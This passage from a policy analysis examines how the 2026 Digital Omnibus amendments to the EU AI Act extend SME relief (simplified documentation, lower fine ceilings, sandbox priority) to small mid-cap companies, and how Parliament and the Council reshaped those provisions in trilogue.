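All this supports the objection that the gains are too small to matter. At the €40 an hour the Commission used elsewhere in the document, €2,000 buys 50 hours of work. No company with 250 staff will decide whether to expand on that basis. Small companies were also asking for different things. In the Commission's consultations, SMEs emphasised guidance, toolkits and subsidised conformity assessments, and businesses generally complained most about the lack of standards.

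Supporters can answer that the estimate leaves out the most valuable part of the relief, the lower ceilings on fines, because fines are not administrative costs. The German AI Association argued that founders and investors need to predict a growing company's exposure, and a maximum fine of a few million euros is easier to plan around than one of €15 million. This is a good argument for the lower ceilings, though nobody has estimated their effect on investment.

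Supporters can also point to the combined effect of relief in many laws, though the evidence for it is uneven. In the May document, the European Commission estimated that lighter GDPR record keeping would save all small mid-caps a combined €560,000 or so a year, but admitted that it had no factual data for some of the assumptions behind that estimate. By contrast, a single small mid-cap that can replace a standard securities prospectus with the shorter version might save about €35,000. The combined savings could matter to a company that benefits from several of these laws, but the AI Act would add little to its paperwork savings.

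### Whether a small maker deserves lighter treatment

The AI Act classifies systems by what they do. A recruitment tool that wrongly rejects older applicants harms them equally whether its maker employs 60 people or 6,000, which raises the question of why the maker's size should affect the rules at all.

The Commission answered that the proposal changed neither the range of systems covered nor the substantive requirements for them. It therefore expected no change in the Act's effect on safety, and the only effect on fundamental rights it weighed in detail was that of delaying the high-risk rules. This is a reasonable answer for documentation, as long as the simplified form still requires enough information. Even the German AI Association, which called the extension "one of the most significant structural improvements in the package", warned that notified bodies could not carry out a genuine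 assessment if the form required too little. It wanted the Commission to design the form with notified bodies and SME representatives. The risk is greater for most Annex III systems, because no notified body will check their documentation for gaps before they go on sale.

The answer works less well for fines, because the duties stay the same but the maximum fine for breaching them falls. The German AI Association replied that fines large enough to threaten a company's survival encourage it to hide breaches. The lower maximum can also be defended as proportionate. A small mid-cap that breaches a high-risk duty now risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, the same share as a multinational with a turnover of €10 billion. Under the old rule, a company with a turnover of €120 million risked up to 12.5%.

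But the harm an AI system causes is not proportional to its provider's turnover. A software company with 300 staff can screen millions of job applicants, and if its tool discriminates, a €3.6 million fine may be small compared with the damage. A high fixed ceiling lets an authority impose a larger fine in such a case. The Commission did not discuss this trade-off in its assessment of the AI amendments' effect on fundamental rights, and it should have. The lower ceilings are probably still defensible for companies that make honest mistakes in their paperwork, but they are harder to defend for a company that knowingly sells a discriminatory system.

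During the Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025, non-governmental organisations, citizens and trade unions raised a broader version of this worry. They were concerned about weaker protection and cautioned against amending the Act. The Commission had not yet published its proposal, so they were objecting to reopening the law, not to the relief for small mid-caps specifically. The two trade associations that specifically backed the provision, ACT and the German AI Association, represent an industry that stands to gain from it.

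### Whether the smallest companies lose out

Help for larger companies can dilute help for small ones. This worry came up in the Council's talks on Omnibus IV, where Denmark's written comments included a proposal to state that SME support "remains a priority". After negotiators reached a deal in June 2026, Parliament's lead negotiator, Mariateresa Vivaldini, said they had "safeguarded the funds earmarked for SMEs" (Mazzantini, 2026, *EU agreement on small mid‑caps*).

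A company of 600 people that uses the simplified form or has a lower fine ceiling takes nothing away from a company of 20. SMEs lose out directly only where help is limited, as with sandbox places and officials' time. They have kept their priority in the national sandboxes, which limits the loss. A more likely drawback is that the simplified form will suit them less well. An SME that competes with small mid-caps also loses part of its relative advantage.

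The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, supports the relief but has doubts about the new category. Its *Digital Omnibus* backed extending simpler documentation, reporting and procedures to small mid-caps, though that recommendation did not single out the AI Act. In a separate commentary, the EESC said the new category might smooth the cliff-edge "a little", but asked lawmakers to stop adding categories and instead "Think Small First" by writing proportionate rules from the start. The European Policy Centre regards "Think Small First" as a political preference for companies that stay small, and would replace it with a principle centred on growth.

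For much of the paperwork, the EESC's sliding-scale approach would address the fairness argument better than a third category of company. Article 17(2) of the AI Act already scales a company's quality management duties to its size, with no sudden change at 250 or 750 staff. Such rules are less predictable than fixed thresholds, because a company and an auditor can disagree about what is proportionate. They also don't suit fine ceilings, which need a definite number.

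### When customers pass their duties on

The German AI Association also warned that larger customers can undo the relief by contract. A bank buying credit-scoring software, for example, can reject the simplified form and insist on a full technical file, regular audits and compensation for any fine it incurs. A supplier with 300 staff that needs the sale will probably agree, and the bank's lawyers will then determine much of its paperwork. The association objected above all to contracts that hold small providers responsible for how a system is used when only the customer controls its use. It asked the legislators to protect proportionality along the whole supply chain.

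This is a weak argument against the extension, because SMEs already faced the same pressure and would still face it if small mid-caps had no relief. It better supports the claim that the savings will be smaller than the Commission assumed. A contract can shift to the supplier much of the cost of meeting the bank's legal duties as a deployer, although the bank remains bound by them. Small mid-caps can also be the stronger party. A company of 700 people can impose the same terms on a supplier of 20, even if it receives relief itself. The Commission has promised guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which may help smaller suppliers negotiate but cannot by themselves override signed contracts.

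## How Parliament and the Council changed the proposal in 2026

Parliament and the Council both accepted extending relief to small mid-caps. They kept the Commission's definition and made few changes to its provisions on documentation and proportionate quality management. Parliament made the change that could cost a small mid-cap the most by excluding fines for prohibited practices from the lower ceilings. The Commission had proposed the lower ceilings for every fine in Article 99, and the Council had accepted that.

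The main record of the negotiations is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 May 2026. Its four columns show the proposal, Parliament's mandate (its opening position), the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. The document is good evidence of which wording each institution wanted, but it rarely includes their reasons.

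### From the mandates to publication

The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The two then negotiated in trilogues, meetings with the Commission to agree the final text of a law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led for Parliament. The second trilogue ended without a deal. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* dates it to 28 March, which must be a slip for 28 April, because Parliament had adopted its mandate only on 26 March. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement at the next meeting, on 6 to 7 May.

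Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the signed version, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

### Who wanted what

| Provision | Commission's proposal | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Draft agreement |
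|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 4 (now recital 6) | Extend SME measures to small mid-caps | Extend them "where appropriate" and safeguard the Act's level of protection | As proposed | Parliament's version |
| Definition (Article 3) | Fewer than 750 staff, plus financial limits | As proposed | As proposed | As proposed |
| Simplified documentation (Article 11(1)) | SMEs and small mid-caps | As proposed | As proposed, with SMEs first | Council's version |
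| Proportionate quality management (Article 17(2)) | Names SMEs and small mid-caps | As proposed | As proposed, with SMEs first | Council's version |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox (Article 57(3a)) | SMEs | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps | Council's version |
| Simplified elements of quality management (Article 63(1)) | SMEs | SMEs "and micro enterprises" | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises | Council's version |
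| Lower fine ceilings for small mid-caps (Article 99) | All fines | Not for prohibited practices, and not for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models | All fines | All fines except those for prohibited practices |

The Regulation matches the draft agreement in substance on every row. The only notable difference is that the recital described the existing relief as measures for "small-scale providers" in May, and for "small-scale operators" in the signed text. In the AI Act, "operators" also include deployers, importers and distributors, so the new term fits the relief on fines better.

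Parliament added the words "where appropriate" to the recital. This gave the legislators a reason to treat small mid-caps differently from SMEs, which the Commission's recital had not done, but it did not remove any particular measure. Parliament also opened the recital by noting that SMEs make up 99.8% of EU companies, and the negotiators changed the figure to "most".

It is more surprising that the Council did not ask to change the definition. It had adopted its higher limits for Omnibus IV six months before its mandate on the AI proposal, and could have asked for them here too. The record does not show why it didn't.

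### Documentation without a deadline

On simplified documentation, the Council only reordered the phrase "SMCs and SMEs, including start-ups" to "SMEs, including start-ups, and SMCs", which has no legal effect. It made the same change in Article 17 and in several lesser provisions, and the negotiators accepted it.

Neither Parliament nor the Council gave the Commission a deadline for the simplified form, but both set one for a related document on the plan for monitoring a system after sale. The Commission had proposed guidance with no deadline. Parliament wanted a template by 2 February 2027, while the Council wanted guidance by 2 September 2027. They agreed on a template by 2 September 2027.

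In February 2026, Denmark asked for guidance on the high-risk requirements to be available at least six months before those requirements apply, according to comments from 21 member states compiled by the Council of the EU's secretariat. With the same lead time, the form for Annex III systems would be due by early June 2027. It is unclear from the record whether anyone proposed a date for the form itself.

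### The missing promise on quality management

In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, the Commission promised guidelines on simplified quality management for both SMEs and small mid-caps, but its amendment to Article 63 covered only SMEs. Neither Parliament nor the Council addressed the discrepancy in its mandate, so the amendment still excluded small mid-caps.

Parliament's amendment to the article added "micro enterprises", which had no effect because every microenterprise is already an SME. The Council's amendment restored the condition that a business have no partner or linked enterprises. The 2024 Act had offered the concession only to microenterprises that met this condition, and the Commission had proposed dropping it and opening the concession to all SMEs. An SME with 100 staff, in which a manufacturer holds 30% of the shares, would have qualified under the proposal but does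 not qualify under the Regulation.

The Commission may have left small mid-caps out of Article 63 by mistake, or it may have narrowed the article late in drafting and failed to update the memorandum. The negotiating document does not show which happened.

### Sandboxes and conformity assessment fees

The EU-level sandbox is the only place where the negotiators clearly gave small mid-caps more than the Commission had proposed. The Commission and Parliament would have given priority access only to SMEs. The Council added small mid-caps, and its version became law. The record contains no explanation, but the change made Article 57 more consistent, because the Commission had already listed small mid-caps elsewhere in the article among the companies whose AI systems the sandboxes should help bring to market.

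No institution proposed changing Article 62, which gives SMEs priority in national sandboxes and lower conformity assessment fees. Parliament and the Council therefore did not negotiate over extending these benefits to small mid-caps.

### How prohibited practices came to be excluded

The Commission's version of Article 99(6) applied the same rule to SMEs and small mid-caps. It would have capped each of their fines under the article, including fines for prohibited practices, at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. The Council kept this rule and again changed only the order, listing SMEs first.

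Parliament moved small mid-caps from paragraph 6 to a new paragraph 6a, which referred to the fine ceilings in paragraphs 4 and 5 but not the one in paragraph 3, on prohibited practices. Paragraphs 4 and 5 cover most other breaches and false information. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice would have been €8.4 million under the Commission's and the Council's versions, but is €35 million under the final text.

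Parliament's paragraph was poorly drafted, however, because it limited "each fine referred to in this Article" to the ceilings in paragraphs 4 and 5. Read literally, this would have capped a small mid-cap's fines for prohibited practices at 3% of turnover or less, while an SME would have faced up to 7% for the same breach. Parliament almost certainly did not intend this, and the negotiators fixed it by applying the paragraph only to "each fine referred to in paragraphs 4 and 5".

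The negotiators also dropped a second exception. Parliament had wanted to deny the lower fine ceilings to small mid-caps that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose providers have extra duties under the Act. Such a company would have faced the higher ceilings even for a breach involving an ordinary recruitment tool. The negotiators may have thought the separate fines for model providers in Article 101 were enough, but the record contains no explanation for the deletion.

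Nor does it explain why Parliament excluded prohibited practices. The exclusion fits Parliament's wording in the recital about safeguarding the Act's protections. It also fits the rest of Parliament's mandate, which included a new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament called this ban a key part of its mandate when it announced the deal. Under the Commission's rule, a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million that sold such a system would have faced a maximum fine of €4.2 million. Parliament would have had trouble defending that figure while campaigning for the ban. This is an inference from the two amendments, however, and the Council wanted a similar ban without changing the ceilings.

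### Changes elsewhere that affect small mid-caps

Some changes outside the small mid-cap provisions will probably matter more to small mid-caps. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training, and it expected this change to produce the proposal's largest saving. The Council kept the Commission's approach, but Parliament insisted on a duty for companies and largely prevailed. Under the agreed text, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. The saving will therefore be smaller than the Commission expected, though nobody appears to have estimated by how much.

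Parliament also strengthened suppliers' duties. When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to help the customer comply. Parliament's mandate specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. It also made breaches subject to the 3% tier of fines. The draft agreement kept most of these changes and did not exempt smaller companies. A small mid-cap can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

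The largest difference for manufacturers was over Annex I. Parliament wanted to regulate high-risk AI in products mainly through the product laws. Its mandate contained twelve new articles, 110a to 110l, amending laws on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and other products. Most of the AI Act, including its quality management duties and fines, would no longer have applied directly to the makers of these products, so small mid-caps among them would have had little use for its concessions. The negotiators deleted the twelve articles, moved only machinery out of the ordinary regime and left the Commission to limit overlapping duties for the other products.

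### How contested the extension was

The extension was one of the least contested parts of the package. In the February comments, no government remarked on the recital that justified it, although Estonia commented on the recitals immediately before and after. This does not prove that nobody objected to the articles, but the governments' general comments also suggest little opposition, since they concentrated on fixed dates for the high-risk rules and on the proposed ban on intimate images. Finland did not want new prohibitions to delay the law, while Ireland supported adding the ban.

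A June 2026 alert on the trilogue result listed the small mid-cap provisions first among those that survived "with only targeted alignment". That description is fair for documentation, where only the word order changed, but it understates the change to fines, which made the maximum for a prohibited practice several times higher than in the proposal. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* was more accurate in describing the relief as extended "while keeping some safeguards", without specifying them.

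Machinery and the other Annex I products were much more divisive than the relief for small mid-caps. Parliament wanted to rewrite a dozen product laws, the Council's mandate offered guidelines on avoiding duplication, and they settled on a compromise that neither had proposed. In the document of 8 May, a note on the rules for authorities that approve notified bodies still referred to "the broader discussion on Annex I". The rows on small mid-caps have no comparable notes, and in nearly all of them the negotiators adopted one institution's wording.

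The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as the European Parliament explained in its summary of the proposal. Parliament and the Council both wanted fixed dates instead, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They disagreed more about the deadline for national sandboxes. The Council wanted to postpone it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, Parliament had not asked for a delay, and they agreed on 2 August 2027.

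The extension was uncontroversial, which helped it pass quickly but may also have left its gaps unexamined. An open dispute over Article 63 would have forced the Commission to explain why the article did not match its memorandum. With the August date approaching and Annex I unresolved, the negotiators had little reason to reopen a provision that everyone supported.
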